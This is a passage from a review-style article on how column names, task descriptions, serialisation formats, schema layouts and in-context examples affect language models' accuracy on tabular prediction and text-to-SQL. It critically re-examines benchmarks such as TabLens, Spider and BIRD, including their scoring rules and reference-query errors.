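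With 256 training rows, the choice of serialisation stopped mattering only among versions that preserved the row's contents. The first four versions in the table were within 0.02 of one another. Fine-tuning can teach a model that the column named "age" records whether someone smokes. Shuffled values still scored lower, perhaps because the researchers had sorted numbers into ten bins before shuffling them, which destroyed their order. The three kinds of model-written text also scored lower, at 0.78–0.80, partly because the models left out details or invented them. GPT-3, for example, added "this car is a good choice" to one description.

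Names inside the cells may remain useful even with a lot of training data. *VRLLM* (2026), a study of card transactions, replaced each merchant's name with a fixed code during fine-tuning and testing, and performance was consistently and substantially worse. Unlike a code, a name such as "City Dental" gives the model information about a merchant that never appeared in the training data.

### Column names and task descriptions together

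In May 2026, Grushina and colleagues published TabLens, a benchmark they built to find out what names, descriptions and in-context examples each contribute. It has 99 datasets, each with two possible labels.

| Group | Datasets | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 24 | Public datasets, three from each of eight fields such as healthcare and finance |
| New | 8 | One dataset per field, released after October 2024 |
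| Model-written | 24 | Imitations of the classic datasets, with labels set by known rules |
| Random | 35 | Meaningless numbers, with labels set by random neural networks |
| Text and table | 8 | Tables that also contain free text, such as reviews or job adverts |

The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All are small or dated by late 2026 standards. The team wrote rows as lists, Markdown or HTML, and also made versions of the list and the Markdown table with placeholders instead of column names. For Dev, the fullest and the barest prompts would look roughly like this:

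```
Predict whether this patient has had a stroke: 0 (no) or 1 (yes).
age = 66, smoker = yes

Classify this row as 0 or 1.
x1 = 66, x2 = yes
```

The next table gives zero-shot ROC-AUC on the classic datasets.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| Description only | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.589 |
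| Names only | 0.682 | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.637 |
| Both | 0.728 | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.677 |
| Gain from both | 0.103 | 0.034 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.113 |

Column names and a task description together added 0.10–0.14 for the four larger models. Names alone helped every model more than a description alone. For GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7 Flash, the two together added more than the sum of their separate effects, plausibly because a model can make better use of the description when the names identify its inputs. For example, an instruction to predict stroke is of limited use if nothing identifies which number is the patient's age.

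The paper says that column names alone recover most of the total gain for four of the five models. For Qwen3-8B, they recover only 44%. It also says that adding the task description to the names gives the larger models a further 0.033–0.055, but its table shows 0.040–0.074. The smallest model did slightly worse, by 0.013, with both the description and the names than with the names alone.

These gains come from information that a better separator doesn't add. Without a task description, the model can't know what 0 and 1 mean, so a low score on the barest prompt isn't evidence that it lacks knowledge about strokes or credit.

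### A scoring rule that hides backward answers

TabLens replaces any score below 0.5 with one minus that score, which probably inflates scores most for prompts without a task description. Those prompts don't specify which class is called 1, so a model may separate the two classes well but reverse the labels, and it then gets the same score as if it had labelled them correctly. Adding a description therefore probably helps more than the table suggests.

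The T0 results show how much such a rule can understate the effect of shuffling values. On the eight of its nine datasets with two classes, T0 averaged 0.61 with the ordinary list and 0.41 with shuffled values. Applying the replacement rule to each dataset would raise the second average to 0.59. This would reduce the loss from 0.20 to 0.02, and incorrect values would seem to have little effect on T0's performance.

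The same problem appears in TabLens's random datasets, where each row is a set of random numbers and a randomly generated neural network decides the label. The zero-shot prompt for these datasets has no real names, no description and no other clue to the rule, so a model should average about 0.5. Yet with five columns, Grushina and colleagues report 0.608 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.602 for Qwen3-14B.

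This is probably because each model has some arbitrary habit, such as answering 1 when most of the numbers are positive. The habit will agree with some random rules and disagree with others, and the replacement makes both look like success. With 50 columns, agreement and disagreement both tend to be weaker, and the reported averages fall to 0.526 and 0.516.

The paper interprets this decline as a threshold. It recommends zero-shot prompting for datasets with an intrinsic dimensionality (a measure of complexity) below about 9, and collecting labelled data for the rest. The random datasets can't support that advice, because they gave the models nothing to base a prediction on at any level of complexity.

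The rule also weakens the paper's statistical test of whether models beat random guessing. No score can fall below 0.5, so a test for scores above 0.5 will almost always pass. The rule raises guessing scores most on small datasets. The smallest dataset has 51 rows, about 15 of them for testing, and a model that guessed on those would average about 0.6 under the rule.

The rule may also hide mistakes in the data. TabLens describes class 1 in the German Credit dataset as "good" credit risk and gives its share as 30%, but Hegselmann and colleagues count 700 good risks among the same 1,000 people. If the prompt has the labels the wrong way round, a model that follows it will rank people in reverse order, and the rule will replace its low score with a higher one. The higher score would be closer to the model's real ability, but it would hide the error in the prompt.

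### The first few examples help most

When the prompt already included column names and a task description, adding solved examples raised scores on the classic datasets, but the gains soon shrank. The last row is for TabPFN-3 Plus, which is a neural network trained to predict labels in tables from labelled rows, but not a language model.

| Examples in prompt | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
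| GPT-4o-mini | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.635 | 0.669 | 0.666 | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.700 | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | – | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

For Qwen3-8B, the first four examples added 0.035, or about 0.009 each. Going from 16 to 64 examples added 0.021, or about 0.0004 each. GPT-4o-mini and all three Qwen models made at least two-thirds of their total gain with the first 16 examples.

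TabPFN-3 Plus kept improving over the same range and reached 0.845, so the extra rows contained useful information that the language models failed to use. The language models' plateau therefore looks more like the result of a limit on learning from examples than of a badly written prompt, at least for these models. Larger models might use the extra rows better.

GLM-4.7 Flash's score fell from 0.748 with 16 examples to 0.723 with 64, but the fall may not be real, so it is weak evidence that too many examples can hurt. In another table in the same paper, GLM's score with 64 examples is 0.751, averaged over the classic and new datasets together. If both 64-example figures covered every dataset, GLM would have to average about 0.83 on the new ones, where it scored only 0.607 without examples. The corresponding figures for the three Qwen models agree to within 0.001. GLM ran on only part of the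 benchmark, so its two averages may cover different datasets.

The comparison with TabPFN-3 Plus has a similar problem. The paper's main result is that zero-shot prompting can match a specialised model given 16 labelled examples. In one table, TabPFN-3 Plus scores 0.736 with 16 examples on the classic datasets, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot score. In the table of results by number of examples, it scores 0.772 with 16, and GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot score matches only what TabPFN-3 Plus reaches with about eight. The paper's text uses the higher figure.

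### What examples can replace

Examples partly made up for missing column names and task descriptions. As the number of examples rose from 0 to 64, the advantage of the fullest prompt over the barest fell from 0.103 to 0.032 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.137 to 0.026 for Qwen3-14B. Subtracting these gaps from the scores in the table above gives a rough estimate of how many examples help as much as names and a description. The estimate is between 8 and 16 for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and fewer than four for Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-4.7 Flash.

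Grushina and colleagues warn that giving only column names or only a task description can be worse than giving neither. This happened when the prompt contained many examples, most clearly for GPT-4o-mini with 64, but not in any of their zero-shot averages. They suggest that partial context interferes with what the model learns from the examples.

The labels may explain this. Column names such as "savings" and "employment" suggest that the task is about credit, and without a description the model may treat 1 as a good risk. If the examples use 1 for a bad risk, they have to override that default. Kossen and colleagues found that even many examples don't easily overturn a preference from training, so the model may predict better with no names at all. But the advantage of full context over none is only 0.032 at that point, so partial context has little room to help.

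Without meaningful columns, the models learned only very simple rules from examples. On the random datasets with five columns, 16 examples raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.602 to 0.748. With ten columns and a more complicated rule, they raised it only from 0.562 to 0.579, and Grushina and colleagues found no statistically reliable gains at higher levels of complexity. Examples seem to work much better when the model has prior information about how the columns might relate to the label.

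With the model-written datasets, the team could also test putting the rules behind the labels into the prompt. In one imitation of a diabetes dataset, a patient counts as diabetic if any of three rules applies, such as having glucose above 120 and a body mass index above 30. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.665 on these datasets with a task description, 0.645 with the rules but no description, and 0.862 with both.

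That 0.862 was the highest score any model reached, but a short program that applied the rules in the prompt would score 1. Adding 16 examples lowered the model's score slightly, to 0.843. The prompt required a reply of a single 0 or 1, which left no room to write out the comparisons. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy on table questions by about 7 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the reply format may explain part of the 0.138 shortfall, rather than an inability to apply the rules.

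### Format matters less than meaning

Grushina and colleagues ranked their five serialisations from best (1) to worst (5) on each of 32 datasets, using prompts without examples. The table gives each serialisation's average rank.

| Serialisation | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| HTML | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| List | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| Markdown, names hidden | 3.81 | 3.31 |
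| List, names hidden | 3.62 | 3.81 |

Both models did worst when the column names were hidden. The paper reports that the best format beats the worst by 1.0–1.5 rank positions, but the worst formats are the ones without names, so most of that gap comes from hiding the names. Among the three formats that kept them, the gap was about half a position, and each model did best with a different one. For both models, the plain list came first on more datasets than any other format but did not have the best average rank.

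Ranks don't show how much the score changed. According to the paper, the differences in ROC-AUC were consistently smaller than those from adding context or examples.

A newer model gave similar results in a much smaller test. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek to predict which patients had lupus nephritis, a kidney disease. GPT-5's accuracy was 77.8% with CSV, JSON and Markdown, and 66.7% with key-value pairs. DeepSeek scored 83.3% with JSON and 72.2% with the other three.

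The dataset has only 87 patients, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 18. GPT-5's drop with key-value pairs and DeepSeek's gain with JSON therefore each amount to two patients. Pavlidis and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is more sensitive to format, but a difference of two patients is too small to establish that. GPT-5's identical scores in three formats are equally weak evidence that its performance is stable across formats.

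They also rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes it harder for a model to recall the original records, but it also hides what the values mean. A patient aged 71 might appear as 1.3, and a model can't recover the age from that number to apply what it learned in training about how age affects the disease. GPT-5's 77.8% may therefore understate how well it would do with ordinary units.

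### Knowledge of the subject or memory of the dataset

Column names such as "age" and "smoker" can help a model in two ways. They can let it use general knowledge, such as that strokes are more common among older people. They can also help it recognize a well-known dataset whose labeled rows were in its training data. Hiding the names removes both kinds of help, so a drop in the score doesn't show which one the model was using. This is a particular concern for the T0 results because, as Gorla and Puduppully point out, nearly all of the public datasets behind them have a high risk of such contamination.

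Models' memory of a table's records also seems to depend on meaningful words. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.79 at completing records from Adult, a well-known income dataset. Its score fell to 0.07 when the researchers disguised the table. On a blood-donation dataset with only four columns, all numerical, disguising the table lowered the score only from 0.38 to 0.33.

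Grushina and colleagues tried to detect memorisation by first testing whether a model recognised each of the 24 classic datasets. They flagged 11 for Qwen3-14B and three for GPT-4o-mini, then asked the models to fill in missing cells from the flagged datasets. GPT-4o-mini got 53% of the cells right for Adult, compared with 38.5% for random guesses based on how common each value was. They rated this as a likely leak. Qwen3-14B beat random guessing by a smaller margin on a telephone-customer dataset, which they rated as suspicious.

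For the other datasets, the paper reports no sign of a leak, but the second step may not have worked properly. Qwen3-14B did worse than random guessing on eight of the 11 datasets, often by a wide margin. On a breast-cancer dataset, it got 1% of the cells right, against 38% for random guesses. Giving a common value every time would have scored far higher, so the model probably misinterpreted the prompt or replied in the wrong format. If so, its low scores don't show that it hadn't memorised the data.

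The datasets released after October 2024 offer a more direct check for memorisation, because they came out after the training cut-off of every model except GLM-4.7 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot average fell from 0.731 on the classic datasets to 0.664 on the new ones, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.699 to 0.657. TabPFN-3 Plus also did worse on the new datasets. It learns from synthetic tables and can't have memorised the classic ones, so Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are simply harder.

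The reasoning is sound, but the numbers are too inconsistent to rule out a modest effect of memory. TabPFN-3 Plus falls by 0.043 in the paper's table, less than GPT-4o-mini's 0.067, but by 0.077 in the text, which is more than GPT-4o-mini's fall. Qwen3-14B's zero-shot score on the classic datasets also differs between tables, at 0.699 in one and 0.733 in two others.

Because there are only eight new datasets, the average also depends heavily on one of them. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.995 at telling giant stars from dwarfs but below 0.57 on four of the others, and its average would be 0.617 without the star dataset. Recently released datasets can also contain older data. The star table has measurements in the style of the Hipparcos catalogue, which dates from the 1990s. But telling giants from dwarfs by their brightness and colour is textbook astronomy, so a model could do it without having seen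 the table.

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) hid column names, label names and task descriptions in six newer datasets. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, without worked examples. Hiding this information lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, with an average drop of 20.1 points across all 24. On a dataset about students, released after the newest of the four models, accuracy fell by 21–33.5 points. On another recent dataset, about rice farming, it fell by only 2–4.5 points, from scores already at 40% or lower.

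The largest losses came from a brain-tumour dataset, where DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%. Reversing its answers would have given 66%, so much of the 55-point loss came from matching "Class 0" to the wrong kind of tumour. Plain accuracy counts such mismatches as errors, while TabLens's replacement rule removes their effect from the score. This may partly explain why the losses Qiu and colleagues report look so much larger, although accuracy and ROC-AUC aren't directly comparable.

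They acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out memorisation. But memory of old benchmark records can't easily explain large losses on newly released or newly generated data, whereas general knowledge can.

Private data gives the cleanest evidence that models use names to draw on prior knowledge. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested T0 on confidential records from a large American health insurer, which it is very unlikely to have seen in training. Most records were too long for T0, so the prompts listed only each patient's age, sex, race and up to about 40 of their most frequent conditions. The next table gives zero-shot ROC-AUC.

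| Information in the prompt | Death | Surgery | Hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and most frequent conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| The same, with names shuffled | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Age, sex and race only | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Shuffling the names removed most of the benefit of listing the conditions, and for hospital stays the model did worse than when given only age, sex and race. T0 had associated conditions such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with a higher risk of death. In the insurer's data, patients with that condition were 2.7 times as likely to die during the period studied. By contrast, rewriting the names of conditions in everyday language or medical jargon changed the scores by no more than 0.01.

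## Writing database queries: how the schema and the examples are shown

A database usually has several linked tables, often too large to paste into a prompt. In text-to-SQL, the prompt gives the model only a question in plain English and the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database computes the answer. In 2023, rewriting the schema changed some models' accuracy by several points, and adding examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by as much as 11 points. The strongest recent models depend less on layout. However, audits of two leading benchmarks found faults in more than half of the questions checked, and these faults can change a score more than most prompt changes do.

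### One schema in two forms

Suppose a clinic keeps its patients in one table and their visits in another. As plain lists, the schema looks like this:

```
patients(id, name, age, smoker)
visits(id, patient, visit_date, diagnosis)
```

The lists don't show whether the "patient" column contains names or id numbers. CREATE TABLE statements, the SQL commands that set up a database, settle the matter:

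```
CREATE TABLE patients (
  id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name TEXT,
  age INTEGER,
  smoker TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE visits (
  id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  patient INTEGER,
  visit_date DATE,
  diagnosis TEXT,
  FOREIGN KEY (patient) REFERENCES patients(id)
);
```

The foreign key in the second table links each visit to a patient's id. For the question "How many smokers have had a stroke?", a correct query is:

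```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patients.id)
FROM patients JOIN visits ON visits.patient = patients.id
WHERE patients.smoker = 'yes' AND visits.diagnosis = 'stroke';
```

Without the word DISTINCT, the query would count a smoker with two stroke visits twice.

The usual score is execution accuracy. A script runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on the same database, and counts the model's query as correct if the results match. An older measure, exact-set match, compares the SQL keywords in the two queries, so it can reject a query that is written differently but returns the right answer.

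### Schemas and instructions without examples

*Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared five prompt templates on Spider, a benchmark with 1,034 questions in its development set. The table gives zero-shot execution accuracy for the models tested, all of which are now obsolete.

| Template | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
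| Lists, no instruction | 74.3% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 28.9% |
| Lists, instruction in English | 72.3% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI's demonstration prompt | 73.9% | 75.5% | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| CREATE TABLE with foreign keys | 72.3% | 74.4% | 71.7% | 43.7% |
| Alpaca fine-tuning template | 73.6% | 69.5% | 63.6% | 30.6% |
| Spread (points) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 14.8 |

GPT-4's spread is small enough to be mostly chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. CREATE TABLE statements were the best format for the two weakest models but tied for worst for GPT-4. Code Llama 34B, an open model trained on code, had the largest spread, scoring 68.5% with CREATE TABLE and 40.3% with the English instruction. Gao and colleagues suggest SQL syntax brings out a model's coding ability. But Code Llama also scored 65.5% with plain lists and no instruction, so the syntax can explain only a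 little of that gap.

The templates differ in several ways, so the team also changed one part at a time. OpenAI's template, for example, includes an instruction to write the query "with no explanation". The next table shows how many points each addition changed execution accuracy across the four templates it was tested on.

| Addition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
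| Foreign keys | −0.2 to +2.6 | +1.1 to +2.9 | −0.4 to +2.1 |
| "With no explanation" | +0.6 to +1.8 | +0.9 to +2.2 | +0.9 to +2.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | not tested | −26.0 to +0.3 | −21.3 to +1.9 |

Most of the gains are too small to trust individually, but the "no explanation" line helped in all 12 comparisons and foreign keys helped in 10 of 12. For Vicuna, adding foreign keys raised accuracy by 5 points with the barest template but lowered it with two others.

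The huge losses from step-by-step reasoning were probably due more to the test than to the models. Gao and colleagues allowed only 200 tokens for the reply and scored the first SQL query in it. A model that reasoned first could run out of tokens, or write a partial query that was scored instead of its final one. GPT-3.5's score held steady only with OpenAI's template, which still told it not to explain. In *ExCoT* (2025), a simple step-by-step prompt made no meaningful difference to the performance of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 Coder.

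### Which examples to choose

Gao and colleagues then added solved examples from Spider's training set, all about databases other than the one in the question. The model could learn from them how to turn a question into SQL and how Spider's annotators tend to write it, but nothing about the target database.

The team compared these ways of choosing them:

1. Pick examples at random.
2. Pick the examples whose questions are most similar to the new one, using a language model's numerical representation of each sentence.
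3. Do the same after masking table names, column names and values. "How many smokers have had a stroke?" then looks much like "How many pilots have had a crash?"
4. Rank by masked question, but put first the examples whose SQL closely resembles a draft query for the new question. Gao and colleagues call this DAIL selection.
5. Use the reference query instead of a draft. This is cheating, but it estimates how far the method could go.

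Each prompt below has three examples, and each example includes its full schema.

| Selection | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.3% | 74.4% | 71.7% | 43.7% |
| Random | 79.4% | 73.6% | 71.6% | 46.9% |
| Similar question | 79.2% | 74.7% | 74.1% | 47.1% |
| Similar masked question | 81.5% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 52.3% |
| Masked question and draft query | 81.7% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 53.6% |
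| Masked question and reference query | 83.4% | 79.2% | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Random examples gave GPT-4 most of its improvement, so seeing what a Spider answer looks like apparently helped more than having a close match. Three random examples raised its exact-set match from 22.1% to 48.9%, which supports this, because GPT-4 had been writing queries that returned the right results but in a different style from Spider's.

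GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 gained nothing from random examples and several points from well-chosen ones. Part of that gain is due to Graphix, a system built specifically for text-to-SQL. Graphix wrote the draft queries, so similar examples could contain hints about the structure of its answer.

### How much of each example to show

An example can show a question and its query with or without the database schema. Leaving out the examples' schemas makes the prompt several times shorter. Gao and colleagues tested both versions with DAIL selection, but showed full schemas for at most five examples.

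| Examples | GPT-4, full | GPT-4, pairs | GPT-3.5, full | GPT-3.5, pairs | davinci-003, full | davinci-003, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 79.5% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 75.3% |
| 7 | – | 83.5% | – | 78.2% | – | 74.4% |
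| 9 | – | 83.4% | – | 77.9% | – | 74.4% |

About three-quarters of GPT-4's total gain came from the first example, much as most of the gain in row prediction came from the first few. GPT-4 did equally well without the schemas, but text-davinci-003 scored about 5 points lower. GPT-4 scored around 2 points lower when shown only the queries than when shown question-query pairs.

The gains from examples are smaller when measured against a better zero-shot template. All the example experiments used the CREATE TABLE template, which tied for GPT-4's worst zero-shot score. GPT-4's best few-shot score was 11.2 points above that score, but only 6.6 points above the 76.9% it reached zero-shot with plain lists and foreign keys. GPT-3.5 scored 78.4% zero-shot using OpenAI's template with foreign keys, just 0.6 points below its best few-shot score of 79.0%. Text-davinci-003 keeps about 90% of its gain,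 rising from a best zero-shot score of 72.6% to 80.5% with examples.

Examples could also lower scores. After fine-tuning on Spider, Llama 7B scored 66.7% zero-shot and 61.5% with five full examples. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to prompts without examples.

### Schema format and examples in newer models

In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) gave 11 models the same schema in four formats. Average accuracy across the models was 75.4% with YAML (indented key-value lines), 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON (a compact format designed for language models). The differences were not statistically significant.

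The format spread was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 9.8–20.1 for the five open models. The study's 8,401 runs average about 100 per combination of model, format and set-up, so a 5-point spread could easily be chance. McMillan's range of 1.6–5.4 points for frontier models includes the smaller GPT-5 mini but leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, whose spread was 12.2.

The open models' large spreads may reflect difficulty finding the schema rather than reading it, since the models had to search for it in files in these tests. When McMillan put the whole schema in the prompt instead, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 70.9% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 60.9% to 74.8%. An unfamiliar format can also make searching harder. In the worst case, Haiku needed 16 searches to find something in TOON that took three in YAML.

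*ReToolSQL* (2026) calls the quality of the schema representation the largest single determinant of correct SQL. It favours M-Schema, which adds each column's meaning, its most common values and a few statistics. If the clinic's database recorded smoking as "Y" and "N", those sample values would stop a model from searching for "yes". These additions give the model extra information, as column names do in row prediction, so their benefit doesn't show that models are sensitive to layout. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) separates content from layout by writing eight versions of a schema's contents in one fixed template.

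Examples still help somewhat, though most of the evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. In *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025), three examples raised GPT-4o's average score from 62.6 to 64.7. The paper says gains level off after two examples, but its figures show GPT-4o gaining 0.5 points from the second and 0.9 from the third. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found its system did best with three examples, and attributes the decline with more to distraction.

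Complicated systems can depend on examples far more than a plain prompt does. *Pi-SQL* (2025) removed the examples from published systems and retested them on BIRD, a harder benchmark than Spider. CHESS, a system that makes several model calls per question, lost 24 points and TA-SQL lost 18.6, while Gao and colleagues' DAIL-SQL was fairly stable. *Pi-SQL* explains that the systems with large losses use examples to show the model how to apply their rules. A low score without those examples would therefore be due more to a broken set-up than to a weak model.

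### New models and better set-ups on BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, many with messy real-world values. It also supplies hints, such as which code in a column stands for a certain kind of school. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top leaderboard score rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. Humans score 92.96%.

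Leaderboard entries usually combine a new model with a new set-up. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports 80.0% for Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini-SQL2 is a specialised system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and separating the model's contribution from the set-up's would require a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plain prompt. Google Cloud reported 76.1% on BIRD's track for single trained models, which restricts retrieval and agent frameworks.

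Some older comparisons on BIRD change one thing at a time. They come from the benchmark's official page (*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*), *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025), and *BAPPA* (2025).

| What changed | What stayed the same | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt to MCS-SQL set-up | GPT-4 | 54.9% to 65.5% |
| Four different set-ups | DeepSeek V3.1 | 66.1% to 68.8% |
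| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemma 3 27B | Zero-shot prompting | 45.8% to 52.4% |
| Qwen3-30B to DeepSeek V3.1 | DSR-SQL set-up | 65.6% to 68.3% |
| No hints to hints | ChatGPT | 26.8% to 39.3% |

The rows use different parts of BIRD, and the two GPT-4 entries may use different versions of the model, so only scores within a row can be compared. GPT-4 scored about 10 points higher with a better set-up. One of the four DeepSeek V3.1 set-ups used no examples and scored 68.3%, almost as high as the best, which used them. The hints changed the scores the most.

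Early reasoning models brought little improvement. *Query and Conquer* (2025) reports BIRD scores of 52.5% for DeepSeek R1, 52.1% for o3-mini and 51.6% for GPT-4o.

Spider 2.0 is meant to resemble work inside a large company. One version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions, runs on the commercial service Snowflake, and uses databases that average 812 columns. On it, *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* reports 35.3% for its full system and 24.5% without the component that selects the relevant parts of the schema. The top entry on XLANG Lab's official leaderboard scored 90.3%, 55 points above that full system. The gap reflects different models and set-ups, and scoring changes may have contributed slightly. Some entries are also given the names of the tables they need, which Lei (2024) supplied in *Spider 2.0* for quick testing, but the leaderboard doesn't rank these entries.

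### When the reference query is wrong

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to look for errors in two benchmarks, and human experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). XLANG Lab updated Spider 2.0's reference queries after this audit, so the current rate may be lower.

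The faults include a reference query in Spider 2.0 that swaps longitude and latitude, and a BIRD hint that equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Some questions are ambiguous, which counts as a fault even if the reference query follows a reasonable reading. On seven Spider 2.0 questions, a system has to delete quotation marks from its results to pass, although the questions don't mention this.

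Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, 12 of which scored higher. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The systems' ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions correlated strongly with their ranking on the full development set (0.85), but only weakly with their ranking after correction (0.32).

CHESS's score rose partly because some of its original answers had been right and partly because the corrections made some questions clearer. CHESS originally failed 38 questions. Correcting only the reference query changed 12 of these to passes, and on 11 of those 12, CHESS's original answer matched the corrected query. So at least 29% of its apparent errors were correct answers. Another 14 failures became passes after Jin and Zhu revised both the reference query and the question or hint, for a total of 26 of 38, or 68%. Similarly,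 Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, report that flawed labels accounted for more than two-thirds of apparent failures in an audit of Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark.

A good answer can be marked wrong even when the reference query is correct. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a list of customers could reasonably contain names, id numbers or both, but most scoring scripts accept only one version.

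Errors in the other direction inflate scores. If no smoker in the clinic's test database has had two stroke visits, a query without DISTINCT returns the right number and passes. For this reason, Jin and Zhu had to alter the data for six of their 100 questions. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors by generating extra databases on which the model's query and the reference query give different results.

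Incorrect queries are also common in the data from which examples are drawn. Zhu and colleagues audited about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set and found that 52.1% had an incorrect reference query. At that rate, three examples drawn at random would all be correct about 11% of the time. Copying the annotators' mistakes can raise a model's score on questions whose reference queries contain the same mistakes. The score of SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52% when Jin and Zhu corrected the benchmark. In two of the answers no longer marked correct, the model had left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had.

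Zhu and colleagues instead trained a model on corrected data. With a plain prompt and a majority vote over 16 attempts, it scored above 92.96% on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, an expert-verified benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. They describe this as surpassing human performance, but the human score of 92.96% was measured on the original BIRD, with its original reference queries.

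## Tabula-8B re-examined: learning the answer format or learning about tables

A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now answers in the form the scoring script expects. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables in 2024, is a good case for telling these apart because its developers released the model, its training tables and its test sets. When two other researchers trained the same base model on general instructions instead of tables, its accuracy on ordinary classification rose about 69% as much as Tabula-8B's had. They also found that several of Tabula-8B's best scores were on datasets with copies in its training collection.

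### What Tabula-8B learned from

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and a public collection of 627 million tables from web pages and GitHub. Filtering left about four million tables, which they call T4. For each table, a program picked one suitable column at random as the label, and the model learned to predict it from the other columns. Dev's row from the patient table would look roughly like this, with brackets in place of the special markers that separate the options:

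```
Predict the value of stroke: [yes] [no]
The age is 66. The smoker is yes.
What is the value of stroke? [yes] [no]
```

Another marker comes just before the answer, and one more comes after it.

During training, several rows from one table appeared in sequence, and the model could use the earlier rows and their labels to predict the later ones. This gave it practice with in-context examples. In a smaller training run, Gardner and colleagues hid the earlier rows. The resulting model did not improve with up to eight examples and got worse with more.

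"Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling" tested Tabula-8B on 329 public datasets. Without examples, the model's accuracy was 17 percentage points above random guessing. With 1–32 examples, it was 5–15 points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN given the same number of labelled rows. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and TabPFN is an early relative of TabPFN-3 Plus. The paper concluded that a language model can transfer what it learns from some tables to others.

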